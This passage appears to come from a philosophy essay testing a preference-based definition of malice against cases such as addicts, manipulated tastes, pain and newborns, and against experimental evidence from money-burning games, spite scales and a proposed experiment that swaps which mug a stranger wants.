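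This defence works only because Jack has decided to quit. Harsanyi held that if a drug user concludes after careful reflection that he is better off continuing, we must accept that as his informed preference. Suppose Ben has read all about lung cancer and would still rather smoke. Ann wants him to live to see his grandchildren, and therefore wants his informed preference frustrated, but she is no more malicious than Jack's friend. Harsanyi thought that we may refuse to buy an alcoholic another drink but have no right to stop him drinking by force. That rule limits what Ann may do, but she could break it out of love rather than malice.

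Replacing the target's actual preferences with informed ones would also exclude some malicious preferences. Suppose Ann hates Ron and knows nothing about medicine. She hopes the pharmacy has run out of B, only because he asked for it. Ron's informed preference is for A, so a definition that considered only informed preferences would not count Ann's hope as malicious. If informed preferences belong in the definition at all, they should be added to the target's actual preferences.

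One well-meaning person is still a problem for the basic definition. Suppose Ann thinks that having your preferences frustrated is what makes your life good, so for Ben's sake she wants his preferences to be frustrated, whatever they are. Like the retributivist, she cannot describe what she wants without mentioning frustration, so the definition classifies her preference as malicious. Counting Ben's informed preferences instead would change this result only if he would share her view once he knew the facts, which seems unlikely.

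### Giving an addict what he wants

Now suppose Ann is Ben's enemy, and Ben is addicted to a drug. Every week she satisfies his most urgent desire by sending him more of it, hoping it will ruin him.

The basic definition usually covers her anyway. Ben wants other things, such as keeping his job and his family, and she satisfies one preference in order to frustrate the rest. Similarly, an enemy of Regan's traveller Jones could buy him a ticket to Chicago, knowing that Jones's friend Brown had moved to Los Angeles. Jones already has a final preference for seeing Brown, and his enemy wants it frustrated, so we don't have to ask what Jones would want if he were better informed. When Ben is mistaken only about means, we can likewise apply the definition using his actual final preferences.

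Informed preferences are needed when ignorance affects what Ben wants for its own sake. Suppose he has been addicted since boyhood and has no wish for any other life because he has no idea what one would be like. Ann knows that he would badly want another life if he understood it, and she sends the drug to keep him from ever having one. Her plan conflicts with none of his actual preferences, but she wants an informed one frustrated. Counting informed preferences does not require a separate standard of what is good for Ben, but somebody must decide what the facts are. Harsanyi admitted that observers with different information will attribute different informed preferences to the same person.

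Another repair is to consider what Ben wants for his life as a whole. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines injecting a person with a drag that makes him wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. He always has a supply, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful. Suppose this happens to Ben, whose preference not to be an addict has a strength of 3, while each morning's desire has a strength of 9. After a year, the satisfied desires add up to 3,285. His preference not to be an addict adds up to only 1,095, even if we count it again every day. A theory that adds up all of a person's desires therefore implies that whoever injected Ben benefited him. Parfit found this implausible and preferred theories that count only "global" preferences, which are about one's whole life or some part of it considered as a whole. Ben's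 preference not to be an addict is global, and the morning desires are not.

The choice between these theories affects how well off Ben counts as being, but it matters less for deciding whether Ann is malicious, because she only has to want one of his preferences frustrated for its own sake. If she makes him an addict because he dreads becoming one, the basic definition counts her as malicious, no matter how many of his later preferences for an injection are satisfied.

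Ben may also have preferences about his own preferences, such as a wish to be free of the craving. It is safer to count these among the preferences that Ann might want frustrated than to use them as a filter that discards any desire Ben would rather not have. If she wants Ben to crave the drug because he hates craving it, she is malicious. Parfit showed that the filter would have an absurd result. A person in great pain intensely desires not to be in that state, and he would prefer not to have this desire, because if he did not dislike the state it would not be painful. The filter would discard his desire, so a definition of malice that used it would not cover his torturer.

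None of these repairs helps with a contented addict. Suppose Ben has thought carefully about his addiction, does not mind it, and cares about nothing he will lose because of it. Ann's parcels then frustrate none of his preferences, whether actual, informed or global. To find out what she wants, we could convince her that his life is going as he prefers. If she is dismayed, she wanted his preferences frustrated and was wrong only about how to do it, so the basic definition covers her preference. If she is satisfied because he is lying in a filthy room, she wanted him degraded whatever he thought about it, and no version of the definition covers that preference.

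### Making Ben want his own ruin

A more ambitious enemy changes what Ben wants. Suppose Ann gets Ben to want to give his house and savings to a sect, and then drives him to the ceremony. If she told him falsely that the sect would look after him, he is mistaken about how to get a secure old age, and she is frustrating his preference for one. But suppose she told him no lies and changed his tastes so that he wanted poverty and obedience for their own sake.

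Counting only informed preferences does little to protect Ben here. As Harsanyi pointed out, correct information is the same for everyone, so people's informed preferences can differ only because of their innate drives, their experiences and the social influences on them. Ann is one of the social influences on Ben, and the taste for obedience she has given him can be as well informed as anybody's taste for music. It is also not spurious in Harsanyi's sense, because Ben isn't acting under a compulsion or deceiving himself about what he wants.

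Ben's preferences before Ann interfered are more useful. A blog post, *Global Preferences* (2005), considers a torturer who gives his victim a strong desire for the torture to end, then fulfils it by stopping. This does the victim no favour, plausibly because the torturer had already violated the victim's strong desire not to be tortured. Likewise, Ben used to want to keep his house, and he would presumably have been appalled at the thought of becoming someone who gave it away. If Ann set out to change him because he had these preferences, she wanted them frustrated for its own sake.

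Ben's loss of his old preferences does not change how we classify Ann's preference, because we classify it by what she wanted when she had it. We can do this without deciding whether Ben's past preferences still affect his welfare. Harsanyi measured how well off a person is by his present preferences alone, so on his theory Ben's old ones would no longer count after the change.

Manipulation could even leave Ben more satisfied. A forum post, *Utilitarianism and the replaceability of desires and attachments*, describes a man who loves his family, philosophy and mountain biking, and a pill that would replace these attachments and raise his lifetime subjective well-being. If Ann slips this pill into Ben's tea because he wants to go on loving his family, her preference is malicious under the basic definition. A utilitarian can therefore disregard her preference, but may still have to approve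 of giving Ben the pill.

The hardest case for a preference theorist is one in which Ben has no earlier preferences. Suppose he is an orphan whom Ann raises from infancy to want only to serve her, and he does so gladly all his life. Parfit argued that we should also consider the preferences a person would have had in the other alternatives. If someone would be mildly glad to have gone to a party and very glad to have stayed at home reading *King Lear*, then staying at home gives him a better evening, even if he would regret neither. This helps if Ben is only mildly glad to serve Ann and would have been very glad of an ordinary life. It doesn't help if Ann raises him so thoroughly that he is gladder to serve her than most people are to do anything.

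We might argue instead that Ben would want to be free if he knew what freedom was like. Harsanyi thought we could often infer a person's informed preferences from what knowledgeable people value. He made an exception for people whose special disability prevents them from benefiting, such as a psychological difficulty in making friends. Ann has given Ben such a disability. Harsanyi also discussed James Griffin's example of a man who dislikes caviar but would enjoy it if he trained his palate. He replied that the man's informed preference is for caviar with a trained palate, not for caviar with the palate he has. Ben might similarly agree that freedom suits people who have grown up with it, and still prefer service for himself.

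The remaining option is to call Ben's devotion spurious. Harsanyi was willing to say this about Rawls's imaginary man who spends all his time counting blades of grass. He argued that the more pointless a person's behaviour looks, the more likely it is to result from a psychological disturbance. This is reasonable if we have other evidence of a disturbance. But if we call Ben's life disturbed only because we cannot see the point of it, we are judging him by our values rather than his. Harsanyi himself ruled this out. He thought it would be wrong to impose our values on a competent adult, and he could not imagine an argument that would prove them a better standard of that person's interests than his own.

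### Leaving nothing to frustrate

Ann may prefer to destroy Ben's ambitions. Suppose he wants to be a concert pianist, and she belittles his playing for years until he no longer wants this and is content to sell pianos. He now has no preference about concerts, so he lacks nothing he wants.

If Ann wanted Ben never to have what he wanted, then destroying his ambition was just a reliable way of making sure, and she would have been just as satisfied if he had kept trying and failed. The basic definition covers this preference. But suppose she would have hated to see him long for the concert hall, and wanted him to have small desires and satisfy them. Then she did not want him frustrated, although she had to frustrate him for a while to get what she wanted.

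Preferences about preferences seem to help here, because people who care about something usually want to go on caring about it. While Ben still had his ambition, he probably wanted to keep it, and Ann made sure that he didn't. This identifies a preference of Ben's that she frustrated, but she is malicious only if she wanted his ambition gone because he wanted to keep it. The switch test can settle this. Suppose instead that Ben's ambition made him miserable and he wanted to be rid of it. If Ann would still want it gone, her preference was merely opposed to his, not malicious.

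Philosophers call preferences adaptive when people have adjusted them to fit limited or oppressive circumstances. *Subjectivism without Idealization and Adaptive Preferences* (2020) argues that it is a mistake to erase or replace such preferences by appealing to ideal conditions such as autonomy. Ben's case supports counting his modest preferences rather than those he would have had if Ann had left him alone. Suppose Carl, who also hates Ben, wants to burn down the piano shop because Ben has grown fond of it. Carl is plainly malicious, but a definition that disregarded Ben's fondness could not explain why. Most people's ambitions shrink as they get older, so replacing adaptive preferences would also require a way to tell oppression from ordinary disappointment. Ben's preferences do not provide one.

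### Pain and the wish for it to stop

Suppose pain is bad for Ben only because he wants it to stop. Does a definition based on frustrated preferences then cover a sadist who wants him to be in pain?

It does, as long as she wants him to feel something he minds. Parfit thought that pains, in the morally relevant sense, are always unwanted when we experience them, and are worse the more unwanted they are. His evidence was that people who take certain drugs report that their sensations have not changed but that they no longer dislike them. We would regard such a drug as an effective painkiller, which suggests that the badness of pain consists in our disliking it. If so, Ann cannot describe the pain she wants Ben to feel without mentioning his dislike of it, whereas the chess player could describe checkmate without mentioning anyone's dislike of it. Ann need not think of what she wants as a frustrated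 preference, provided she would lose interest in a sensation if Ben stopped minding it.

Only a particular kind of dislike counts. Kelley, in *Subjective Theories of Ill-Being*, defends the view that a painful experience is bad for someone if and only if he has a negative attitude to it for its own sake, because of how it feels. A dieter who dislikes the smell of fresh cookies only because it tempts him has no such attitude to the smell.

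This changes the verdict on most penitents, who want to undergo a painful discipline. If Ben did not dislike how the discipline felt, it would hardly be a penance. He wants the whole experience, including a sensation he dislikes in itself, just as Freud, near the end of his life, preferred thinking in torment to taking painkillers that would cloud his mind. If we consider Ben's preferences separately, as we did with Ann's, then her wish that he hurt is a wish to frustrate one of them. Her wish falls outside the definition only if he has come to like the sensation itself, or at least not to mind it.

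Patients with pain asymbolia, a rare effect of brain damage, report feeling pain but say that it doesn't bother them, and they don't pull away from a pinprick. Suppose Ben has this condition, and Ann pricks him with a pin. If she gives up when she learns that he doesn't mind, she had a malicious preference that pricking him could not satisfy. If she knows he doesn't mind and carries on because she wants him to have the sensation, she is not malicious on the basic definition, unless she also wants to frustrate some other preference, such as his wish not to be injured. This verdict seems correct if Parfit is right that a pain nobody dislikes isn't bad.

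Many philosophers accept dolorism, the view that pain is bad because of how it feels. Pain that people don't mind is a difficulty for this view, and so is pain that they enjoy. *Why is Pain Bad?* (Blog of the APA, 2025) gives deep massage and very spicy food as examples of the latter. In *The badness of pain*, Bradford (2020) proposed, as a compromise, that pain is bad because of how it feels unless the person's attitude cancels the badness. In *Pain, Dislike, and Experience*, Kahane argued that even if pain is bad only when we dislike it, the feeling may still be what makes it bad. His argument weakens Parfit's inference from the drugs, since the facts about them fit either explanation.

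A definition of malice, though, depends less on why pain is bad than on whether anyone can suffer without minding. If Ben dislikes every sensation that is bad for him, a sadist who wants him to suffer always wants something that Ben has a preference against. The two definitions give different results if a pain can be unpleasant without being unwanted. The Philosophers' Magazine's *When Pain Isn't Painful* considers the possibility that patients with asymbolia still have unpleasant pains, but that brain damage has removed their normal desire not to have unpleasant experiences. If Ben is like this, and Ann wants, for its own sake, his experience to be unpleasant, the suffering-based definition counts her preference as malicious and the preference-based one does not.

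Other unpleasant feelings raise a similar question. Suppose Ben has won a prize, but Ann tells him he has lost so that he will spend the afternoon disappointed. His preference for winning is satisfied, but a preference theorist will say that he would also rather not feel disappointed. Fanciullo (2025), in *Desire, Aversion, and Welfare*, argues that such an aversion cannot be what makes disappointment bad. In his view, we feel anxious when we think we are getting something we are averse to, so if Ben were averse to his disappointment, he would feel anxious about it. But anxiety is bad too, and explaining why would require a second aversion, which would cause more anxiety, and so on without end.

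Fanciullo adds that people who learn they can't have pizza for dinner feel disappointed without also feeling anxious. A preference theorist could reply that we feel anxious about missing a flight because it hasn't happened yet, and that disliking a present feeling need not produce another feeling. In any case, the definition requires only that Ben has the aversion and that Ann wants it frustrated, whether or not the aversion explains why disappointment is bad.

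### Victims with few preferences

Eden Lin argued in *Against Welfare Subjectivism* (2017) that we should test theories of welfare by what they imply about newborn infants. Most of the repairs above fail this test. A newborn has no preferences about its life as a whole or about its own preferences. When we ask what it would want if it had all the relevant information and made full use of it, we are no longer asking about a newborn.

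The wish not to be in pain is the one repair that still works, provided that a very simple aversion counts as a preference. Kelley argues that it should. A baby only has to dislike its pain, not judge it to be bad, and the same goes for many animals. *In defence of welfare subjectivism* proposes that welfare depends on judgements of what is good or bad for oneself in those who can make them, and on desires in everyone else. A definition of malice works better if it counts simple aversions in everybody, since torturers of adults exploit them too.

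One of Bradford's objections to attitude theories is that some pain is so intense that it leaves no room for any attitude. Kelley replies that a simple aversion might survive even then, and that a theory could also count the aversion the person had beforehand. The second reply covers someone who tortures an adult, but not someone who inflicts overwhelming pain on a newborn that has never felt pain. In that case, the preference theorist has to insist that the baby is averse to the pain while it lasts.

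Simple aversions can also be whimsical. In one of Bradford's examples, a toddler dislikes his mother's kiss, but it is hard to believe that the kiss is bad for him. Counting his dislike does not make his mother malicious, because she does not kiss him to annoy him. An uncle who kisses him only because he squirms does have a very mild malicious preference.

A tormentor might want something other than pain for a baby. Suppose Ann gives the newborn Ben a drug that painlessly stunts his mind, so that he will grow up wanting only food and warmth, which she will provide. He now has no preference about his mind, and he never will. The table shows whether each definition classifies Ann's preference as malicious in this case and the earlier ones.

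| What Ann wants | Basic definition | With repairs | Suffering-based definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her child kept out of the road | no | no | no |
| An addict's hopes ruined because he has them | yes | yes | only if she wants him to suffer |
| An addict denied a life he would want if he knew about it | no | yes, with informed preferences | only if she wants him to suffer |
| A contented addict degraded, whatever he thinks of it | no | no | no |
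| Ben's tastes changed because he wants to keep them | yes | yes | no, if he is to be content |
| Ben brought up to serve her gladly | no | only with an outside standard | no |
| Ben to have only small ambitions, whatever he wants | no | no | no |
| A newborn in pain that it dislikes | yes, if simple aversions count | yes | yes |
| Ben in unpleasant pain that he does not mind | no | no | yes |
| A newborn's mind painlessly stunted | no | only with an outside standard | no |

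The suffering-based definition does better on unpleasant pain that Ben does not mind, but it does not cover the contented servant or the stunted child. Covering them would require something like what Parfit called an objective list, on which some things are good or bad for people whether or not they want them. His examples of bad things include being manipulated and being deprived of liberty or dignity. A preference theorist who rejects such a list could appeal to the horror that nearly everyone else would feel at what Ann has done to Ben, but that horror is an external preference, and Harsanyi excluded external preferences.

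## Checking the definition against people's choices

So far we have stipulated what Ann wants. But a utilitarian who wants to exclude malicious preferences has to identify them in real people, who seldom admit to them, so the obvious evidence is what people choose. If Ann gives up something of her own to make Ben worse off, she may want him frustrated for its own sake, but she may also be envious, afraid of him, confused or bored.

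Economists study such choices with money-burning games, in which a player can destroy another player's money without gaining any of it, and often has to pay to do so. *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies of these and similar games, with 24,086 participants. On average, people destroyed something in about 30 percent of the cases in which they could. It is much less clear how many of them had a frustration preference, because each design rules out only some of the other explanations.

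### Burning the money of the lucky

The original game comes from Zizzo and Oswald's *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?* (2001). In it, 116 people, mostly students, played in groups of four. They first bet for ten rounds. The two players in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet got extra money to bet with and another gift at the end, and everyone knew this. These two had about £11 each on average, and the other two about £6. Each player could then destroy any amount of the others' money, at a price of 2, 5, 10 or 25 pence per pound destroyed, depending on the session.

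Most players (62.5 percent) burned other players' earnings, and the average player lost 48.7 percent of her earnings to burning. The price of burning had no detectable effect on whether people did it, although they destroyed less at 25 pence.

Zizzo and Oswald tried to rule out error. Players could try out their decisions on the screen before making them, and about half the sessions included an extra spoken explanation. Even without the players who seemed to have misunderstood, the share of burners was 62 percent.

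The design does not rule out envy or a sense of unfairness. The unlucky players burned money that others had received as gifts more than money that others had won by betting, so they apparently cared about who deserved what. The lucky players showed the opposite pattern. Zizzo and Oswald suggest that the lucky players expected others to burn their money and retaliated in advance. In Zizzo's *Fear the evil eye*, only one randomly chosen player's decision took effect. If Ann's decision counts in this version, nobody else's does, so she has no loss to avenge. Almost half the players still burned money, though some may have resented what they thought the others had tried to do.

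When Ann pays 25 pence to destroy a pound of Ben's, she gains 75 pence relative to him, so a wish to be ahead could explain her choice just as well as malice. In *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, a review of these experiments, Jeon and Mago (2026) report that destruction almost always costs the destroyer less than it costs the victim. They give one exception, a four-player game in *How to prevent destruction* (Müller and colleagues, 2022), where the destroyer pays as much as each of the others loses, so she ends up poorer and no further ahead of anyone. Müller and colleagues still found substantial destruction, which neither a wish for money nor a wish to be ahead can explain.

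Destruction fell to almost zero when the experimenters gave the players something else to do and described the money as joint property. Jeon and Mago take this as evidence that boredom causes much of the destruction in such games. A strong wish to see other people frustrated would presumably persist even when players had another activity.

### Hiding behind chance

Abbink and Sadrieh (2008), in *The Pleasure of Being Nasty*, tried to remove every conventional motive for harming someone. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to rate magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings at no cost. In one version, the partner could see exactly what the student had done, and students destroyed money in only 8.5 percent of their decisions. In the other, a random amount was also destroyed, so the partner usually could not tell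 who was responsible, and the rate rose to 39.4 percent.

The rating task took up most of the time, which reduced boredom and made it less obvious that the experimenters were interested in destruction. Partners had the same expected earnings, and students who had earned little in a round did not destroy noticeably more, so envy is an unlikely explanation. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people take pleasure in being nasty. They acknowledged that some students might have destroyed money because they expected their partners to do the same.

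Making destruction free also creates a problem. Someone who destroys Ben's money when it costs her nothing may have a very weak ill will, like that of the bidders who consider other people's payoffs only to break ties, or she may care only about her own money and have no reason to leave his alone.

In *The Moral Costs of Nastiness*, Abbink and Herrmann (2009) therefore charged players for destroying their partner's money and had each pair play only once. According to Jeon and Mago, the price was a fifth of the damage, and 25.8 percent of players paid it when chance could hide what they had done, compared with 10 percent when it could not. Indifference to the partner's earnings cannot explain why they paid. However, more than half of those who destroyed money when chance could hide it expected their partner to destroy theirs.

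### Destroying from ahead

*Reference Point Effects in Antisocial Preferences* (Abbink, Masclet and van Veelen, 2011) studied a choice in which the victim had no move to make, so retaliation was impossible. Half of the 318 people recruited in Rennes could pay 10 points to destroy 50 of a passive partner's points. These deciders faced a series of such tasks, in which either the decider or the victim started with anything from 50 to 600 points. One task, drawn at random, counted for real money.

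Deciders destroyed money in 25.2 percent of cases. They did so more often when they were ahead, and in a third or more of cases when they were very far ahead. Aversion to inequality can't explain this, because somebody averse to inequality might destroy money when she is behind, but wouldn't pay to widen the gap when she is ahead. Deciders also destroyed money more often when both started with 50 points than when the victim was richer, which envy can't explain.

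A wish for a larger lead can explain the destruction. If Ann gives up 10 points to destroy 50 of the victim's, her lead grows by 40, which is worthwhile if she values each point of lead at more than a quarter of a point of her own. The design also allows another explanation. Destruction left the victim with nothing whenever the decider was level or ahead, but with at least 50 points whenever she was behind, so some deciders may have cared less about being ahead than about leaving the victim with nothing.

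Abbink and colleagues offered other participants the same outcomes described as gains. In the loss version of one task, both people start with 50, and the decider can move them to 40 for herself and 0 for the victim. In the gain version, they start with 40 and 0, and she can move them to 50 each. Refusing is now the destructive choice, because she gives up 10 points to deny the victim 50. Deciders made the destructive choice in 24.0 percent of cases, almost the same rate as before, but the earlier pattern reversed, and they now made it more often when they were behind.

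The similar overall rates suggest that people were not just accepting whatever they started with, or acting for the sake of acting. The reversed pattern is harder to reconcile with the idea that a preference is a ranking of states of affairs. If Ann ranks 40 for herself and nothing for Ben above 50 each, she should choose it however the experimenter describes the options.

One reply is that what Ann does is part of the state. She may want to thwart Ben herself, and taking 50 points from him feels more like thwarting him than failing to give him 50 does. This reply has some merit, since a final preference for thwarting Ben also counts as malicious. But if every change of wording creates a new state, then no pattern of choices can be inconsistent, and it becomes very hard to infer what Ann would want in one setting from what she chose in another.

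Refusals are also hard to interpret, because someone who turns down an unequal offer may only be annoyed at getting so little. Suppose an experimenter offers Ann one sweet and Ben four. In one version, neither gets anything if Ann refuses. In the other, Ben keeps his four sweets whatever she does. If Ann is only annoyed, she should refuse in both versions. If she refuses only when this deprives Ben, annoyance doesn't explain her choice. She may want him frustrated, or she may want to avoid ending up with less than he has, since only a refusal that deprives him closes the gap.

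### Burning a peaceful partner's money

A newer experiment separates retaliation from spite directly. Staněk, Krčál and Čellárová (2025), in *Money burning is driven by reciprocity rather than spite*, had 300 students play the ordinary game, in which each of two players has 60 Czech crowns and can burn 30 of the other's for free. They also asked the students what they would do if their partner had burned money, and if their partner had not. Finally, each student had 30 crowns and could burn the money of a partner who had 60 and no decision to make. The students can be sorted into types by their answers.

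| Type | Burns if the partner burned | Burns if the partner did not | Burns a richer, inactive partner's money | Share of students |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nice | no | no | no | 45.3% |
| Reciprocal | yes | no | no | 45.0% |
| Averse to inequality | yes | no | yes | 6.0% |
| Spiteful | yes | yes | yes | 1.7% |

The remaining 2 percent answered inconsistently, which suggests few students chose at random out of indifference. In the ordinary game, only 8.6 percent burned money, and about a fifth of them were spiteful. Staněk and colleagues also did not find more burning when chance could hide it, although their sample gave them a 93 percent chance of detecting an effect as big as Abbink and Herrmann's.

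The share of students in this experiment who count as malicious depends on how we treat conditional preferences. Staněk and colleagues do not regard the reciprocal students as antisocial, because they leave peaceful partners alone. But the basic definition includes the words "at least under some conditions", so it covers any of them who wanted a hostile partner's preferences frustrated for its own sake. The share could then be anything from under 2 percent to nearly half. Even the 1.7 percent is uncertain, because Staněk and colleagues count a wish to beat one's partner as spite and do not try to separate it from a wish to harm.

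Games in which only one player can destroy money have given mixed results. Jeon and Mago describe an experiment by Abbink and de Haan in which players could pay to wipe out an opponent's earnings and put the opponent out of action. The destruction rate was 77.8 percent when both players could do this and zero when only one could. In other one-sided games, Kessler and colleagues found that 15.5 percent of players destroyed money, and Chowdhury and colleagues found that 11 percent did. Jeon and Mago infer that some people destroy out of pure malice. They also report a rival suggestion that some players like to influence what happens to others, for better or worse. In a field experiment in Namibia, 16 percent of those who destroyed money had also given more than the median amount to a common fund.

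### "Mine" or "hers"

In money-burning games, the experimenter has to guess at motives from rates of destruction. Guha (2017), in *Testing for Malice*, proposes a procedure meant to identify the malicious person. It is based on the story of King Solomon, who had to decide which of two women was a child's mother.

Ann and Ben both want a prize that they cannot share. Ann either claims it or gives it up, and Ben hears her choice before making his own. If only one of them claims the prize, that person gets it. If both claim it, the experimenter keeps it and charges each of them a tiny fee. If both give it up, a coin toss decides who gets it.

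Suppose Ann has claimed the prize. If Ben isn't malicious, he gives way, because claiming it too would cost him the fee and gain him nothing. If he is malicious, and her going without is worth m to him, claiming it gains him m minus the fee, so he claims it as long as the fee is smaller than m. If Ann has given the prize up, Ben claims it whether he is malicious or not. A malicious person therefore always claims the prize. If Ann is not malicious and knows that Ben is, she expects him to claim it and gives way at the start to avoid the fee.

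If they both claim the prize, the experimenter concludes that both are malicious and stops. Otherwise, the experimenter brings out an identical prize and lets Ben speak first. Neither participant knew that there would be another round.

| Who is malicious | Who gets the prize when Ann speaks first | Who gets it when Ben speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Both | nobody | no second round |
| Only Ann | Ann | Ann |
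| Only Ben | Ben | Ben |
| Neither | Ann | Ben |

When both are malicious, the experimenter can then raise the fee in small steps until one of them gives way. Suppose Ann gives way first, at 60 pence. She would rather let Ben have the prize than pay 60 pence to stop him, so her malice is worth at most 60 pence to her. The procedure gives an upper bound only for Ann, the less malicious of the two, because Ben now gets the prize and no longer has to pay.

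The procedure requires Ann and Ben each to know whether the other is malicious. If they are strangers, Guha has them speak at the same time over many rounds. A malicious person should claim the prize every time, and a person who isn't malicious should learn to give way to a rival who always claims it. But someone who only wants prizes could also keep claiming them to teach the other to give way, which costs little because the fee is tiny.

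Guha's definition of malice is also wider than the basic definition, because it covers anyone who gains something when the other person goes without the prize. The rival at the gardening society, for example, values a medal at 1, being ahead of Ben at 1 and being behind him at −1. If Ben claims the only medal, giving way leaves her at −1, but if she claims it as well, she loses only the fee. She will always say "mine", as a malicious person would. Ann will do the same if the prize is a bottle of whisky and she thinks Ben drinks too much. Guha's procedure can show that Ann would pay to keep something from Ben, but not her reason for doing so.

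### Asking people whether they are spiteful

Psychologists have tried to measure spite by asking people about it directly. In *The Psychology of Spite and the Measurement of Spitefulness*, Marcus, Zeigler-Hill and colleagues (2014) introduced a Spitefulness Scale, on which people rate how much they agree with 17 statements. They tested it on 946 college students and 297 other adults, according to Oakland University.

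A respondent who agrees with the best-known statement says she would take a punch if somebody she did not like would then receive two. That sounds malicious, but her reason for disliking the person matters. One respondent may be thinking of a man who bullied her sister, and another of a colleague who has done nothing to her, yet both get the same score. The first is much closer to the retaliator, who would have wished the man no harm if he had behaved better. The second may be malicious in the narrower sense too, if nothing the colleague could do would satisfy her. Exchanging one punch for two also leaves the respondent better off than her enemy, so it raises the same doubt as burning a pound for 25 pence. Asking about a stranger as well, and about taking two punches so that the other person receives one, would help to separate these motives.

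Another statement concerns a driver who takes her time leaving a parking space because someone else wants it. In *Spite raised to a new scale*, Marcus told Washington State University that people do take longer to leave when they see somebody waiting. This is closer to the basic definition, because she delays in response to the other driver's wanting the space. But she may just dislike being hurried. We could ask what she would do if the other driver wanted her to stay, perhaps because his friend's car was boxed in behind hers and he was enjoying the friend's annoyance. She would then have a reason to hurry away if she wanted the other driver frustrated, but not if she only disliked pressure.

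Zeigler-Hill, Vonk and colleagues (2025), in *Spitefulness and envy*, provide further evidence that the scale picks up grievance. They found that spiteful people's envy may be partly due to caring about whether they are treated fairly but not whether others are. They also found an indirect link between spitefulness and benign envy, through a tendency to see oneself as a victim.

A utilitarian would have trouble using Spitefulness Scale scores in any case. Marcus said of a five-point difference between two people on a scale of aggressiveness, "I don't really know what that means" (KNKX 2014). A spitefulness score likewise gives little help in deciding how much to subtract from a total when Ann wants Ben to fail.

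### Reversing what Ben wants

All these methods measure whether Ann would reduce Ben's money, rewards or comfort, and use these as proxies for what Ben wants. The proxies are usually good, since nearly everyone prefers more money to less. But because the experimenters never vary what Ben wants, they cannot distinguish a frustration preference from an opposed one. Suppose Ann destroys Ben's money because she would rather the university kept it for research. She would still want this if Ben had taken a vow of poverty and hoped to leave with nothing, so hers is an opposed preference and not a frustration preference.

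To apply the switch test, an experimenter needs something that Ben could as easily want as not. Suppose he will receive either a green mug or a blue one, of equal value. He privately tells the experimenter which he prefers and how much he would pay to get it, so that the experimenter knows he cares. Ann, who will never meet him or see the mug, has £2 of her own. Before learning his preference, she states which mug he should get if he prefers green, which he should get if he prefers blue, and the most she would pay for her choice in each case. The experimenter then reveals Ben's preference and draws a price at random. If the price is no higher than Ann's limit for that case, she pays it and Ben gets the mug she chose. Otherwise a coin toss decides. She gains nothing by misstating her limit, because it determines only whether she pays, not how much.

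Suppose Ann would pay up to 30 pence for Ben to get the blue mug if he prefers green, and up to 10 pence for him to get the green one if he prefers blue. The two amounts add up to 40 pence, and half of that, 20 pence, is the strength of her wish to frustrate him. Her liking for blue mugs adds 10 pence to the first amount and takes 10 pence off the second. If she had no wish to frustrate him, she would pay up to 10 pence for him to get the blue mug in both cases.

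This design avoids several earlier difficulties. Ben has no way to harm Ann, so she has nothing to retaliate for. The mugs are worth the same, so choosing between them does not put her ahead of him financially. Neither mug is a loss or a gain, which removes the framing that reversed the results in Rennes. A bored participant could amuse herself just as well by giving Ben the mug he wants. The coin toss lets Ann hide what she has done. To add the no-desire test, the experimenter could let Ann choose between two people who will each get a blue mug, one who wanted green and one who doesn't mind. If she pays to give the mug to the disappointed person, she wants something more than for certain wishes to go unfulfilled.

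The drawback of asking for both answers at once is that it draws attention to the reversal. Karakostas and colleagues found that people are more destructive when they have to state in advance what they would do in each possible case. The experimenter could instead show each participant only one version of Ben, with one preference, and compare the average answers of the two groups. That would show whether frustration preferences were common, but not which participants had them.

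Even a clear reversal would leave some doubt about why Ann wanted Ben frustrated. She might think that small disappointments are good for people, or she might want to be more satisfied than he is. The experimenter would have to test for each of these separately. A failure to reverse would be even less informative, because few people care whether a stranger gets the wrong mug. Someone who would not pay a penny for that might still pay a lot to see her brother-in-law's business fail, but no experimenter could ethically offer her the chance.
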